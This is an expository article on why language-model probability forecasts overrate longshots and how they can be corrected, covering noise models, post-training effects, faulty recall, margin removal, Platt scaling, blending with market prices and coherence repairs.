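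The theory is easy to test if d is the same for every question. The average answers for two complementary outcomes must then total 100%, whatever the wording, and each additional outcome must raise the total by d. The average answer to any question cannot be lower than d. If a model's answers about nearly impossible events average 2%, then d is at most 0.02, and the answers for ten outcomes can total at most 116%. A larger total would need another cause. The theory also could not explain overrated longshots in a model whose separate answers for a long list of outcomes total 100%.

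### The first test on language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, were the first to test both noise models on language models. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. Their 24 pairs of events concerned English weather and world politics in 2025, such as whether a random day would be rainy and whether it would be cold. They asked separately about each event and about combinations with "and", "or" and "not", then combined the answers into sums that probability theory fixes at zero. Two of these are:

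P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0
P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

Under either noise model, the true probabilities in each sum cancel, leaving +d for each plus term and −d for each minus term. The first sum has two plus terms and two minus terms, so it should average zero. The second has one more plus term than minus terms, so it should average d. Sums with two extra plus terms should average 2d.

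All four models showed this pattern, as people do. The larger model in each family had smaller deviations. Zhu and Griffiths also repeated each question five times and found that answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least near 0% or 100%, as the Bayesian sampler implies.

This is good evidence of a pull towards the middle but weak evidence that noise causes it. As Zhu and Griffiths point out, someone who answered 50% to everything would produce a similar pattern, with sums of 0, 0.5 and 1. The finding about variation is also weaker evidence than it appears, because answers that average 2% and cannot go below zero have little room to vary.

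The answers also could not distinguish between the two noise models. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian sampler on theoretical grounds. They argue that a model trained to predict the next word implicitly infers the hidden process behind the text, so its answer blends evidence with a prior. The argument assumes that the order of the observations does not matter, which they acknowledge may not strictly hold for the tokens a model reads.

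### Later tests

More recent systems give mixed results. The first four rows of the table come from *Beyond Calibration*, which tested two systems on 160 items with three labels each, exactly one of which applies. The systems were Jev, the commercial decision service, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The figure here uses Qwen's token probabilities.

| System and questions | Expected total with a constant d | Average total found |
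|---|---|---|
| Jev, three labels | 100% + d | 114% |
| Jev, a label and "either of the other two" | 100% | 100.4% |
| Jev, a label and "not" that label | 100% | 105.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, three labels | 100% + d | 71% |
| GPT-5, four combinations of results in two states | 100% + 2d | Within about 0.1 points of 100% |

The first row implies a d of 0.14 for Jev. With that value, the noise models predict an average answer of 62.0% to "either of the other two", and Jev's average was 62.4%. They also predict 62.0% for "not" the label, which describes the same event, but Jev's average for that wording was 67.4%.

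A constant d of 0.14 would also keep Jev's average answer to any question at 14% or more. Jev gave answers as low as 1%, and repeating a request changed its answer by only 1.2 points on average, so random variation does not explain such low answers. The sum of Jev's answers about a label and its negation differed from 100% by 14 points on average when the answer about the label was between 30% and 70%, but by less than 2 when it was at most 10% or at least 90%. Any noise in Jev must therefore shrink towards the ends of the scale, where longshots are.

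Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities for the three labels total 71%, whereas noise would push the total above 100%. The probabilities it wrote out for the same labels total about 103%, so the direction of the error depends on how the probabilities are elicited. Both systems also gave "either of the other two" less probability than "not" the label, by 5 points for Jev and 6 for Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities. Support theory, which explains unpacking in people, predicts that naming the alternatives would raise their probability.

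The GPT-5 figure comes from *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026), which repeated a study in which people judged who would win various states in the 2020 US presidential election. GPT-5 answered 78 questions in each of 553 sessions, each time in the role of one of the original participants. The probabilities of the four possible combinations of winners in any two states should total 100%. GPT-5's answers differed from that total by 0.1 points on average, which implies a d of at most about 0.0005. People's answers differed from it by 125 points, more than the 100 points that would result from answering 50% every time.

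GPT-5's prompt included its seven most recent answers, which could help it keep new answers consistent with earlier ones. Its training data may also have included the election results, although it was told to answer as if it did not know them. It gave Trump the better chance in Georgia, which Biden won, so it did not simply report the results.

Despite the near-perfect totals, 18.8% of GPT-5's "A and B" judgments were higher than its answer for A or for B alone, and 18.7% of its "A or B" judgments were lower than one of those answers. The two kinds of error had a correlation of 0.97 across sessions. Imannezhad and colleagues see this as a sign of a single mechanism, but arithmetic could also produce it. If a model's answers satisfy P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B), then putting "A and B" 5 points above A forces "A or B" 5 points below B.

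Versions of both noise models explain such errors by assuming more noise for combined events, which makes unlikely combinations look too likely. Not all of the gaps that Potash measured between direct and calculated answers fit this explanation. For claims made up of several parts, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers were 0.22 higher in log odds than the calculated ones when the prompt stated every probability, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's were 0.32 lower when the prompt used only words.

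Two other findings are difficult to attribute to noise. In Cho and Koshiyama's matched pairs, the probabilities of success and failure added up to between 92% and 113% on average in six models, while noise should leave the average total at 100%. If GPT-OSS-120B estimated probabilities by sampling eight cases, five answers about a 10% event would all agree only about 2% of the time, but Andrews and Sarkar found 95% agreement. Its incoherence depended more on what the prompt contained. Adding the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" significantly increased the profit available from betting against its answers. An error that stays the same each time a question is asked could still vary between questions like noise, so repeated answers alone do not rule out the noise theory.

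A single constant noise level therefore does not fit Jev, Qwen3.8-27B or GPT-5. The pull towards the middle could still vary with the question, but that explanation makes fewer predictions and is harder to refute.

### Post-training that rewards caution

Alur and colleagues suggest a cause with no counterpart in betting. They write that hedging towards 50% probably comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part of post-training that uses people's ratings of answers to guide the model. Raters might dislike confident mistakes more than they value confident successes, which would teach the model to keep its forecasts near 50%.

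A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose training penalises a forecast s by the size of its miss raised to a power k, and the event has probability q. The expected penalty is

q(1 − s)^k + (1 − q)s^k.

For k above 1, the forecast that minimises it satisfies

logit(q) = (k − 1) · logit(s).

This is the calibration line with slope k − 1. The Brier score has k = 2, which gives a slope of 1, so the best forecast is the true probability. With k = 3, the score penalizes large misses more heavily and the slope is 2, so the best forecast for a 5% event is 18.7%. With k = 1.5, the slope is 0.5 and the best forecast is 0.3%, which is overconfident. Training on ratings could therefore make forecasts underconfident or overconfident, depending on how harshly raters treat large misses.

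The evidence that post-training causes hedging is indirect. The allowance for unknowns in o3's forecast about the swimming record is consistent with it. Alur and colleagues also found that changing the prompt did little to reduce hedging, as one would expect if training had caused it. But averaging could explain some of the compression in their system, and changing the prompt would not remove that either. However, Lu found overconfidence in several post-trained models. Cho and Koshiyama's before-and-after comparison shows that post-training changes probabilities, but without real outcomes it cannot show whether post-training compresses them.

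One could test this directly by asking the same model, before and after post-training, to forecast events with known outcomes, and comparing the slopes of single runs. Until someone does this, the explanation is a reasonable conjecture.

### Faulty memories of similar events

The noise model in *Surprisingly Rational* assumes that some cases are misread, and language models do recall past events incorrectly. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly recalled Anna Sawai's Emmy win but dated the ceremony 22 September instead of 15 September.

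Errors about outcomes matter more for a forecast. Suppose a model draws on 100 past cases, two of which ended in Yes, and has the wrong outcome for 5% of the Yes cases and 5% of the No cases. On average, it then counts 1.9 real Yes cases and 4.9 false ones, and estimates the probability at 6.8% instead of 2%. There are more false Yes cases than real ones because almost all the cases ended in No. The same error rate would make very likely events look less likely.

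Bhaskara and colleagues tested whether faulty recall is associated with poor forecasts in Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model to recall the outcomes of 1,300 Polymarket contracts from 2023 and 2024, with supporting facts. They graded each recollection as wrong, right but with factual errors, or fully right, and counted separately the cases where the model remembered nothing. The models also forecast other contracts without being able to search. For each forecast, the researchers found the ten most similar past contracts and checked how well the model had remembered them.

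Misremembering similar contracts was the best predictor of poor forecasts. A model's squared forecast error was about 0.02 higher for each of the ten similar contracts that it remembered wrongly rather than partly correctly, but only about 0.007 higher for each one that it did not remember at all. The link between good recall and good forecasts disappeared when Bhaskara and colleagues replaced the similar contracts with randomly chosen or very different ones.

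The comparison accounts for some contracts being harder and some models being better overall. It cannot rule out that a model had less training text on certain subjects, which would harm both its memory and its forecasts. For contracts still open, the researchers measured error against the market price instead of the outcome, so a model that corrected a mispriced longshot would count as less accurate. Faulty recall predicts worse forecasts in these models, but the researchers measured only the size of the errors, not their direction, so it is unknown whether faulty recall makes the models overrate unlikely events.

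### Odds and commentary in training text

A model could also learn the bias from bettors. If its training text includes bookmakers' odds, it may have learned probabilities for certain kinds of longshot that include the bookmaker's margin. Commentary could have a similar effect if articles about surprise wins outnumber articles about expected ones.

None of the experiments described so far tests whether a model picks up market bias from odds in its training data. GPT-4.5 copied market prices from its prompt, which is different from absorbing thousands of odds in training. If a model remembers how past Polymarket contracts ended, that does not show that it remembers their prices.

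Two tests could show whether a model's bias comes from absorbed betting odds or from noisy judgment. The first uses contests with only two possible winners. A model that reproduced bookmakers' odds would also reproduce the overround, so its probabilities for the two sides would total more than 100%, while noise would leave the average total at 100%. The second uses sports where the market has a reverse bias, such as baseball and ice hockey. A model that had absorbed those odds should underrate longshots in these sports, whereas noise should make it overrate longshots in every sport. The model would have to answer both tests without searches or prices in the prompt.

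### Evidence for each cause

| Cause | Can it affect a model's forecast? | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Love of risk, impatience | No, but it could affect an agent's trades | None from forecasts |
| Disagreement between traders | Not through a plain average | Ruled out by the arithmetic |
| Bookmakers' protection, fees | No | Ruled out, as there are no bets |
| Averaging partly informed forecasts | Yes, if runs have different evidence | Sound in theory, size not measured |
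| Noisy judgment or a prior near 50% | Yes | Moderate for four older models, mixed for newer ones |
| Neglect of unnamed alternatives | Yes | Naming them had the opposite effect in two systems |
| Shading towards equal shares | Yes | Not tested directly |
| Post-training that rewards caution | Yes | Weak and indirect |
| Faulty recall of similar events | Yes | Moderate for larger errors, none for their direction |
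| Odds absorbed in training | Yes | Not tested directly |

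## Correcting single forecasts by recalibration and by market prices

A user can correct a stable error in forecasts without knowing its cause. Bettors do this when they turn a bookmaker's odds into probabilities, and developers do it when they adjust a model's forecasts to fit past outcomes. Each correction assumes the error has a particular shape, so a correction that improves one forecaster's probabilities can make another's worse.

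### Three ways to remove a bookmaker's margin

Suppose a bookmaker offers decimal odds of 1.25 on a home win, 6.00 on a draw and 12.00 on an away win. The implied probabilities are 80%, 16.7% and 8.3%, a total of 105%. Let π be an implied probability, p the corrected one and B the total, here 1.05. Three common methods bring the total to 100%:

- Proportional normalisation divides every figure by the total, so p = π/B.
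- The power method raises every figure to the same power, p = π^k, and picks the k that gives a total of 100%. Here k is 1.078.
- Shin's formula comes from his model of a bookmaker who faces insiders. It solves (1 − z)p² + zp = π²/B for each outcome, where z is the insiders' share of the betting, and picks the z that gives a total of 100%. Here z is 2.6%.

| Method | Home win | Draw | Away win | Average loss on a home bet | Average loss on an away bet |
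|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 76.2% | 15.9% | 7.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Power | 78.6% | 14.5% | 6.9% | 1.7% | 17.5% |
| Shin | 77.8% | 15.2% | 7.0% | 2.8% | 15.8% |

The last two columns show what bettors would lose if the corrected probabilities were right. Under proportional normalisation every bet loses the same percentage, so using it assumes that the odds contain no favourite–longshot bias. The power method puts more of the margin on longshots, but without a theory of why a bookmaker would do so. Shin's formula has a similar effect and is based on such a theory, that bookmakers are protecting themselves against insiders. In this example the power and Shin methods differ by only 0.1 points on the away win, and both are about a point below the proportional figure. Choosing the method that suits a given bookmaker requires testing them on past results.

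### Why models need a different correction

In Shin's formula, z is the share of insiders in a betting market. Nobody bets against a model when it answers a question, so z has no meaningful interpretation there. The formula still produces a z if a model's separate answers total 114%. If they total less than 100%, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's did for success and failure, z is negative.

The other two methods can also fail, because all three lower every figure when the total is too high. In the earlier five-candidate election, compression gave the favourite 74% instead of 80% and each longshot 10% instead of 5%. Proportional normalisation then lowers the favourite to 65%, Shin's formula to 69% and the power method to 71%. The longshots improve, to between 7% and 9%, but the favourite moves further from 80%. Multiplying every answer's log odds by 1.34 undoes the compression, raising the favourite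 back to 80% and lowering each longshot back to 5%.

Most forecasting questions are asked on their own, so a single forecast of 5% can't be corrected by rescaling a set of probabilities to sum to 100%. The correction has to be based on how often events with similar forecasts have happened.

### Platt scaling and extremizing

Platt scaling applies the calibration line to each forecast:

logit(corrected) = a + b · logit(stated).

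Developers usually fit a and b to questions with known outcomes. The constant a corrects a lean towards Yes or No. A slope b above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, and a slope below 1 moves them towards it. When a is zero, the formula is the same as

corrected = p^b / (p^b + (1 − p)^b),

where p is the stated probability. Alur and colleagues use a = 0 and b = √3, or about 1.73. A forecast of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1. Raising 1.5 to the power 1.73 gives odds of 2.02 to 1, or 67%.

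| Stated | Corrected | The correction lowers the expected Brier score if such events happen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | less than 2.8% of the time |
| 30% | 18.7% | less than 24.4% of the time |
| 60% | 66.9% | more than 63.4% of the time |
| 85% | 95.3% | more than 90.1% of the time |

The last column is the midpoint between the two forecasts, because the forecast closer to the true frequency has the lower expected Brier penalty. The first row shows how strong the correction is for longshots. In the Kalshi example, contracts priced at 5 cents win 3% of the time. A model with the same error would need a slope of only 1.18. With a slope of √3, its forecast would go from 2 percentage points too high to 2.4 too low. A logarithmic score penalizes this change more. On Metaculus's scale, the model would average about 1.9 points less per question than if it had kept its 5% forecast.

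Extremizing is any correction that moves forecasts away from 50%. One version averages the log odds of several forecasts of the same event and multiplies the result by a constant. Alur and colleagues prove that this is Platt scaling applied to a geometric mean. Averaging the log odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, and the constant is the slope b in Platt scaling.

The two procedures can still give different answers, because most systems average probabilities, not log odds, before scaling. If one run of a model gives 1% and another gives 50%, the average probability is 25.5%, and multiplying its log odds by √3 gives 13.5%. Averaging the log odds of the two runs gives the equivalent of 9.1%, which becomes 1.8% after the same scaling. A single very low run therefore lowers the final forecast much more when developers average log odds.

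### The AIA Forecaster's comparison

Alur and colleagues compared four corrections on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024. They took the value √3 from a 2022 proposal by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden to avoid tuning it to their own test. For the other settings, they fitted each correction either to the rest of the same questions or to an older set collected by Danny Halawi and colleagues.

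| Correction | Brier score with b = √3 | Fitted to the same question set | Fitted to the older set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremizing the average log odds | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line (least squares) | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Every method improved on the uncorrected score of 0.1140, but some only slightly. Isotonic regression replaces the formula with a step function. It changes the forecasts in each range to the frequency at which their events happened, provided that the steps never go down. The function can fit any curve that never falls, but a few hundred outcomes leave little evidence for each step. If none of the 20 events with the lowest forecasts happened, it changes all forecasts in that range to 0%. When Alur and colleagues fitted it to the older questions, it improved the score by only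 0.0006.

A straight-line correction can also produce impossible probabilities. A line that leaves 50% unchanged and raises 60% to 67% would turn 20% into −1%. Log odds avoid this problem because they stretch out the ends of the scale.

Platt scaling may have improved the score slightly less than the table suggests. The complete AIA system also scored 0.1076, and it includes the supervisor model, which improved the score to 0.1125 before any scaling. If the table's figure includes the supervisor, scaling accounts for 0.0049 of the 0.0064 gain.

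Scaling only the system's forecasts would exaggerate its lead over the superforecasters, whose forecasts also improved with a slope of about 1.7. Without scaling, the superforecasters' median scored 0.1110 on these questions. Alur and colleagues found that the scaled system still scored better than the superforecasters' forecasts scaled with their best slope.

### The same slope applied to GPT-5.1

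Yuan and colleagues used √3 scaling as a baseline for their own method. Their forecaster was OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a web search tool, tested on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. The scaling made the Brier score 1.68% worse, raising it from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They report no significance test for this difference, so it may be due to chance, but they did not find the improvement that Alur and colleagues found.

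Scaling also made the forecasts less coherent. The average squared error in the totals for an event and its negation, which should be 100%, rose by 61%. Scaling leaves a total of exactly 100% unchanged but usually magnifies any discrepancy. For example, answers of 60% and 55% become 67% and 59%, raising their total from 115% to about 126%.

The difference in models could explain the conflicting results. Alur and colleagues mostly used o3, which came out about seven months before GPT-5.1. If the newer model hedges less, a slope chosen for the older one would push its forecasts too far toward 0 or 1. The prompt for GPT-5.1 included a warning that scoring would penalise overconfidence. This should have encouraged hedging and made scaling more useful, so the prompt does not obviously explain the conflict.

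The questions differ too. Yuan and colleagues gave equal weight to 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from databases, and the best slope may not be the same for both.

Averaging seems to me the most testable explanation, since Alur and colleagues scaled a forecast based on ten runs. Averages of partly informed forecasts tend to be too moderate, while single runs contain random errors that scaling enlarges. An appendix by Yuan and colleagues describes their scaled forecasts as an ensemble mean, but the uncorrected score in their comparison, 0.1517, is for single runs, and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1417.

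Suppose the right probability is 67%, and a model answers 40% in half its runs and 80% in the other half. The mean is 60%, and multiplying its log odds by √3 corrects it to 67%. Applying the same scaling to each run instead gives 33% and 92%, which raises the runs' average Brier penalty from about 0.045 to 0.088. Yuan and colleagues had ten runs for each question, so they could test this explanation by applying √3 to the ten-run means. Neyman and Roughgarden proposed their constant for combining several forecasts, which is another reason not to apply it to one run.

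### Corrections that depend on the source or the question

If different kinds of question have different errors, one slope for all of them is a compromise. Murphy therefore fitted a version of Platt scaling with an extra constant for each source of questions:

logit(corrected) = a + b · logit(stated) + δ,

where δ is specific to Polymarket, Metaculus, DBnomics or another source. A penalty on large values of δ keeps sources with few questions from getting extreme corrections.

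The formula only partly suits the problem Murphy describes, overconfidence on Polymarket questions and underconfidence on DBnomics questions. A constant moves all of a source's forecasts in the same direction. With δ = 0.5, for example, 5% becomes 8%, which reduces overconfidence, but 95% becomes 97%, which increases it. Correcting overconfidence at both ends would require a separate slope for each source. The constant works well if nearly all of a source's forecasts are low.

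Neither ordinary nor per-source Platt scaling clearly helped Gemini 3.1 Pro overall, but in preliminary tests both helped Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Murphy measured the gains on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. Ordinary Platt scaling added 0.72 points when the forecasts used market prices and 1.48 when they did not. Per-source scaling added 0.98 and 1.80 points respectively. At an index of 70, a one-point gain lowers the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.084.

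Murphy's test of Gemini may also overstate how much the corrections help, because Murphy left out one forecast at a time and fitted the formula to the rest, which could include forecasts of the same question for other dates.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* makes the correction depend on the text of the question as well as the forecast. Its Beta–Bernoulli calibrator, published in May 2026, is a small language model with about a billion parameters. It takes the question and another model's forecast and produces a distribution over the event's probability. The mean of the distribution is the corrected forecast, and its spread shows how uncertain that forecast is. The calibrator was trained on 7,824 settled Metaculus and Polymarket questions, using their outcomes and also the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus or the movement of prices on Polymarket.

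The raw forecasts in this study were overconfident, so a correction had to move them towards the middle, the reverse of extremizing. On 1,614 later questions, the results for Claude Sonnet 4 were:

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.146 | 10.4 points |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 3.4 points |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 3.8 points |
| Beta–Bernoulli calibrator | 0.125 | 2.7 points |
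| Human forecasts and market prices | 0.061 | 5.5 points |

The study's Platt scaling uses the stated probability instead of the usual log odds. This gives forecasts of 0.1% and 1% almost the same corrected probability, so the method is poorly suited to longshots.

Much of the calibrator's gain may come from learning which kinds of question usually resolve Yes. A version trained without any initial forecast scored 0.140, better than the 0.146 for Claude's uncorrected forecasts. That version was much worse at ranking events by likelihood, so Claude's forecasts added information. The calibrator can also change the ranking because it can correct two forecasts of 20% differently, whereas Platt scaling gives both the same correction.

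Calibration alone can do little to make forecasts accurate. The human forecasts and prices in the last row of the table had a larger calibration error than any of the corrected forecasts but less than half their Brier score.

A correction fitted on one platform can increase calibration error on another. In a further test on 3,208 Kalshi questions, Platt scaling fitted to Metaculus and Polymarket raised the calibration error of Qwen3-32B from 9.7 to 14.8 points, and isotonic regression raised it to 14.1. The Beta–Bernoulli calibrator lowered it to 5.9. The increases may have occurred because the share of Yes outcomes differs between platforms, which would make a constant fitted on one platform wrong on another.

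### Recalibrating the prices themselves

In principle, the same methods work on market prices. Qiu and Qiu tried to correct Polymarket's temperature contracts with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that, unlike a single slope, can bend differently at low, middle and high prices. They fitted it to 1,585 events from December 2025 to May 2026, rescaled the corrected prices to total 100% for each event, and tested the correction on 310 events in July.

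The corrected prices scored slightly better, but none of the gains was statistically significant. For instance, the average logarithmic penalty fell only from 1.4450 to 1.4445. Qiu and Qiu explain that most low and mid-range prices were already close to the right frequencies. The large errors were in late prices for favourites, which made up a small part of the data.

The curve's formula also doesn't account for the time left. The error on cheap contracts changed direction as the peak approached, so a curve fitted to all periods together would average errors that ran in opposite directions. Recalibration therefore may not improve a market's prices overall, even when one part of the market has a clear bias.

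### Blending a forecast with the market price

A blend is a weighted average of a market price and a model's forecast:

blend = w · price + (1 − w) · forecast.

It can beat both of its parts. For any weight w between 0 and 1,

Brier(blend) = w · Brier(price) + (1 − w) · Brier(forecast) − w(1 − w) · D,

where D is the average squared gap between price and forecast. The first two terms are a weighted average of the separate scores. The last term is the gain from combining them, and it is larger when the two disagree more. A less accurate forecaster can thus improve a market price if it makes different mistakes.

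Alur and colleagues tested this on 322 contracts about politics, economics and technology that settled between April and May 2025, excluding contracts with little trading. They forecast each contract on five dates, for a total of 1,610 questions. Market prices had a Brier score of 0.111 and the AIA system 0.126. The best blend gave the price a weight of 0.67 and the system 0.33, and scored 0.106 on questions not used in the fitting.

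These scores imply that D is about 0.043, which corresponds to a typical gap of 21 percentage points between system and market. This disagreement is substantial, and enough of it was useful to outweigh the system's lower accuracy. The 95% interval for the system's weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47, which supports including the system. But the interval is probably too narrow if it treats five forecasts of one contract as independent.

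On 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, blending the system's forecasts with the market price did not help. The system scored 0.075, the price 0.097 and the blend 0.079. Alur and colleagues report the same 0.075 for the system when its prompt included the market price, and 0.085 when it did not. The system's forecasts thus appear to have used the price already, which would explain why adding it again did not improve the score.

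A forecast made from a prompt that includes the market price is also a kind of blend, but the model sets the weights and may set them badly. On the same questions, a model without web search improved from 0.116 to 0.103 when the prompt included the price, but copying the price would have scored 0.096.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets* (Halldórsson, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft, reports less encouraging results. Polymarket prices were more accurate than the language models' forecasts for every model, prompt, combination of models, stage of the market and level of trading. A regression that combined prices with model forecasts matched the market in some cases but failed to generalise to new data under realistic conditions. A regression with a coefficient for every input can fit chance patterns more easily than the AIA blend, which fits only the weight w. This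 is especially true if the models' forecasts resemble one another. The two studies also used different models and news searches, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

### Four agents and a bookmaker at the World Cup

Agents that search the web can find the odds for themselves. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four of them forecast all 104 matches of the tournament about a day before kick-off. Each agent gave probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw. The researchers compared them with bookmakers' odds after removing an average overround of 5%. Lower is better for both scores:

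| Forecaster | Brier score, summed over three outcomes | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmakers | 0.4688 | 0.807 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 0.806 |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.4706 | 0.803 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.4729 | 0.814 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 0.820 |

No agent beat the bookmakers' Brier score, but Grok and Claude did slightly better than the bookmakers on the logarithmic penalty. Differences this small over 104 matches are weak evidence of who forecasts better. In addition, the odds for the knockout matches were opening odds, which may have been older than the agents' information.

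The agents' probabilities that the first-named team would win correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the bookmakers'. This was true even of Gemini, although only 12% of its explanations mentioned odds. Because the agents and bookmakers disagreed so little, D is small, and blending their probabilities could gain almost nothing.

Like the bookmakers, the agents also gave their most likely outcome too low a probability on average. Favourites with implied probabilities of around 48% in the bookmakers' odds won 62% of the time, and those at around 62% won 78% of the time. Favourites at around 81% won about as often as expected. Betting 100 dollars on the bookmakers' favourite in every match would have made a profit of 1,041 dollars, or 10%.

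One tournament cannot establish a bias, because if 35 matches fell into each group, chance alone would often move a group's win rate by 8 points. But if the favourites were underpriced, forecasts that followed the odds so closely could not have corrected the mistake. The agents' bets against the favourite did not show useful judgment of their own either. Ding and colleagues found that these bets lost 24% for Claude, 14% for ChatGPT and 12% for Gemini. Grok gained 33% on them, but it placed only five.

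### Correcting the price before using it

A blend of the model's forecast and the market price has a share of the market's bias equal to the weight on the price. Suppose a contract costs 5 cents and wins 3% of the time, and the model correctly forecasts 3%. With a weight of 0.67 on the price, the blend is 4.3%. Someone who paid 4.3 cents would lose 31% of the stake on average. This error adds only 0.0002 to the expected Brier score, so it barely affects the fitted weight, which depends almost entirely on larger disagreements between the model and the market in the middle of the probability range.

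To keep the longshot bias out, a developer could correct the price first:

1. Remove the margin. For odds, use the power method or Shin's formula if past results show that longshots carry more of it. On an exchange, take the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell.
2. Fit a calibration line to settled contracts on the same subject and at the same distance from settlement.
3. Check on later contracts that the corrected price does better than the original, and keep the original if it does not.
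4. Ask the model for its forecast without showing it any price, then fit the weight w using the corrected prices.

The third step matters because the bias is not universal. The weather spline brought no clear gain, and some sports markets underprice longshots, so a standard correction would make their prices less accurate. The check should include returns at low prices as well as the Brier score. A developer who prefers to put a price in the prompt could give the corrected one, but the model may still find the original through a search. None of these blending studies tested whether correcting the price first improves the result.

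Suppose the model gives 4% to the same contract. Blending this with the uncorrected price gives 4.7%, and someone who paid that much would lose 36% on average. If past contracts support a correction from 5% to 3%, the blend is 3.3% and the loss falls to 10%. Applying √3 to the uncorrected blend would give 0.5%, about a sixth of the true chance, and anyone who sold the contract at that price would lose heavily.

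## Making related forecasts agree without losing accuracy

Correcting related forecasts one at a time can make them inconsistent. Suppose a model gives the three candidates in an election 50%, 30% and 20% chances of winning. Multiplying each forecast's log odds by √3, as Alur and colleagues do, leaves the first at 50% but lowers the others to 19% and 8%, so the total falls from 100% to 77%. If the two lower figures are right, the first candidate's chance is 73%, not 50%.

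The formula treats each candidate as one side of a two-way contest. A version for a whole list raises every probability to the power √3 and divides each result by their sum, which gives 61.8%, 25.5% and 12.6%. This version requires the full list, but forecasting systems usually answer each question separately, so developers need ways to repair forecasts that already disagree.

### Three mechanical repairs

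The simplest repairs use only the probabilities themselves:

- Dividing by the total keeps the ratios between the forecasts.
- Projection finds the coherent set that requires the smallest sum of squared changes. On a list of exclusive outcomes, this usually means adding the same number of points to every forecast, or subtracting it.
- An arbitrage-style adjustment shifts every forecast's log odds by the same amount. Prices would end up there if an arbitrageur took the largest guaranteed profit from the kind of market maker that Paleka and colleagues use to measure inconsistency, with a separate market for each outcome.

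| Repair | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, after scaling by √3 | 50% | 19% | 8% | 77% |
| Dividing by the total | 65% | 24% | 11% | 100% |
| Projection | 58% | 26% | 16% | 100% |
| Arbitrage-style adjustment | 61% | 27% | 12% | 100% |

The choice of adjustment method matters most for longshots. Suppose a favourite has 70%, a rival 40% and five longshots 2% each, for a total of 120%. Dividing by the total leaves each longshot at 1.7%, and the arbitrage-style adjustment leaves it at 1.4%. Projection cuts all five longshots to zero and leaves the favourite at 65% and the rival at 35%. A forecast of 0% receives an infinite logarithmic penalty if the event happens.

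Projection can also keep outcomes from being left with very low forecasts, because it raises every forecast when the total is below 100%. This may explain a result in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026), which split Polymarket's lists of outcomes among four models and then combined their forecasts. A simulated bettor divided money in proportion to the forecasts, which is equivalent to dividing each forecast by the total. Across 162 bets, projecting the forecasts first typically made the share of money on the eventual winner 1.8 times as large. With four stronger models, the gain was only about 11%, and its interval included zero.

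### When projection helps

Kotawala proves that projection cannot increase the total squared error of a set of forecasts if the true probabilities obey the same rules. For a list of n outcomes whose total misses 100% by E, and where no forecast reaches zero,

squared error after = squared error before − E²/n.

Projection removes the part of the error that all the forecasts share, and leaves the rest. In the table, the true chances are 80%, 15% and 5%, and the errors are in squared percentage points.

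| Fault | Forecasts | After projection | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are 4 points too high | 84%, 19%, 9% | 80%, 15%, 5% | 48 → 0 |
| Only the favourite is wrong | 65%, 15%, 5% | 70%, 20%, 10% | 225 → 150 |
| Two errors cancel out | 75%, 15%, 10% | 75%, 15%, 10% | 50 → 50 |

In the second row, projection spreads the error in one bad forecast over two good ones. The total error falls by a third, but the longshot's forecast doubles from the correct 5% to 10%, and someone who paid 10 cents for that contract would lose half the stake on average. Dividing by the total would do better here, giving 76%, 18% and 6%, because the error was in the largest forecast.

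When Kotawala scored the combined forecasts against actual outcomes, projection lowered the Brier score by 0.0137 for events and their negations, by 0.0076 for groups containing "A and B", and by 0.0048 for partitions. For groups containing "A or B", the score rose by 0.0027 (p = 0.07). Kotawala attributes the increase to a few questions whose recorded outcomes did not fit the supposed relation.

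Projection can make forecasts less accurate when the assumed relation between them is wrong. The earlier pair of questions, about Elon Musk being removed as Tesla's chief executive or still holding the job, leaves out the possibility that he resigns. If the chances are 10% for removal, 80% for staying and 10% for resigning, forecasts of 10% for removal and 80% for staying are both correct. Projection would raise them to 15% and 85% so that they total 100%.

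### ArbitrageForecaster

In 2024, Paleka and colleagues turned their measure of inconsistency into a forecasting method called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, it generates related questions, asks a model for all the probabilities, applies the arbitrage-style adjustment and returns the adjusted probability for the original question.

One round does not guarantee agreement, because the method adjusts each forecast using a different set of related questions. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The method then adjusts the first forecast to about 55% and the second to about 65%. Applying the method again to the adjusted forecasts narrows such gaps, but each added round multiplies the number of model calls. With all ten of the paper's checks, one round takes 49 calls per question, so four rounds would take 49⁴, or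 nearly 5.8 million.

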